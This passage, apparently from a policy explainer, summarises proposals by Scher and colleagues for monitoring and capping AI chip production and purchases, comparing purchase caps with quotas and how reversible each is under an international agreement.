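Inspectors could monitor production more easily than purchases because there are so few factories. Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring HBM production, processor dies and packaging first. They also argue that inspectors could use AI chips' large memory and specialised circuits to distinguish them from phone processors made on the same lines.

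Purchases get harder to monitor as clusters get smaller. Scher and colleagues estimate that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres with the computing power of 10,000 H100s, but that finding those with fewer than 100 might be quite difficult. A purchase cap that covered only the largest buyers could still work reasonably well, since five American companies own most of the world's AI computing power.

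Legal authority matters as much as what inspectors can see. The US government can limit what American companies buy, but most of the factories are in Taiwan and South Korea. It could put pressure on both countries through equipment and trade, or seek their agreement. Scher and colleagues hope that Taiwan would accept inspections under a special arrangement, as it already does for its nuclear facilities.

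A purchase cap and a quota impose costs on different companies. A purchase cap lowers the price, so chipmakers lose money and buyers not covered by the cap pay less. A quota raises the price for every buyer. If the demand elasticity is 1, a quota that cuts chip sales by 10% leaves chipmakers' total revenue unchanged and reduces their production costs. Chipmakers might therefore oppose a quota less strongly than a purchase cap, while AI companies would have more reason to oppose it. Chipmakers would still lose the chance to grow, which is worth a great deal in a market that has been expanding so fast.

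Both policies become harder to reverse over time. A government can repeal a purchase cap in a day, but if TSMC has delayed building factories because of it, buyers will wait two to four years for the missing capacity. A quota that leaves machines idle or making phone processors is quicker to undo, because the factories can return to AI chips within months. If a government has closed the factories and their engineers have left, recovery could take much longer.

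Scher and colleagues see easy reversal as partly a danger, because a country could leave the agreement and try to build superintelligent AI before anyone could stop it. They estimate that such a country might need a decade or more to rebuild if governments had dismantled existing chips and the supply chain. They still prefer to keep factories running under inspection, because the chips have valuable safe uses, and they treat a complete production ban as a fallback in case monitoring fails.

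A yearly production limit offers only partial protection against such a withdrawal because it leaves spare factory capacity in place. If factories can make 100 chips a year and the limit allows 50, a country that controls those factories can double its output within months of leaving. To slow that increase, the coalition would have to limit factories and chipmaking equipment as well as chips. The draft partly does this by requiring the Executive Council's unanimous approval for transfers of chipmaking equipment, even between members, whereas chip sales between members are normally allowed.
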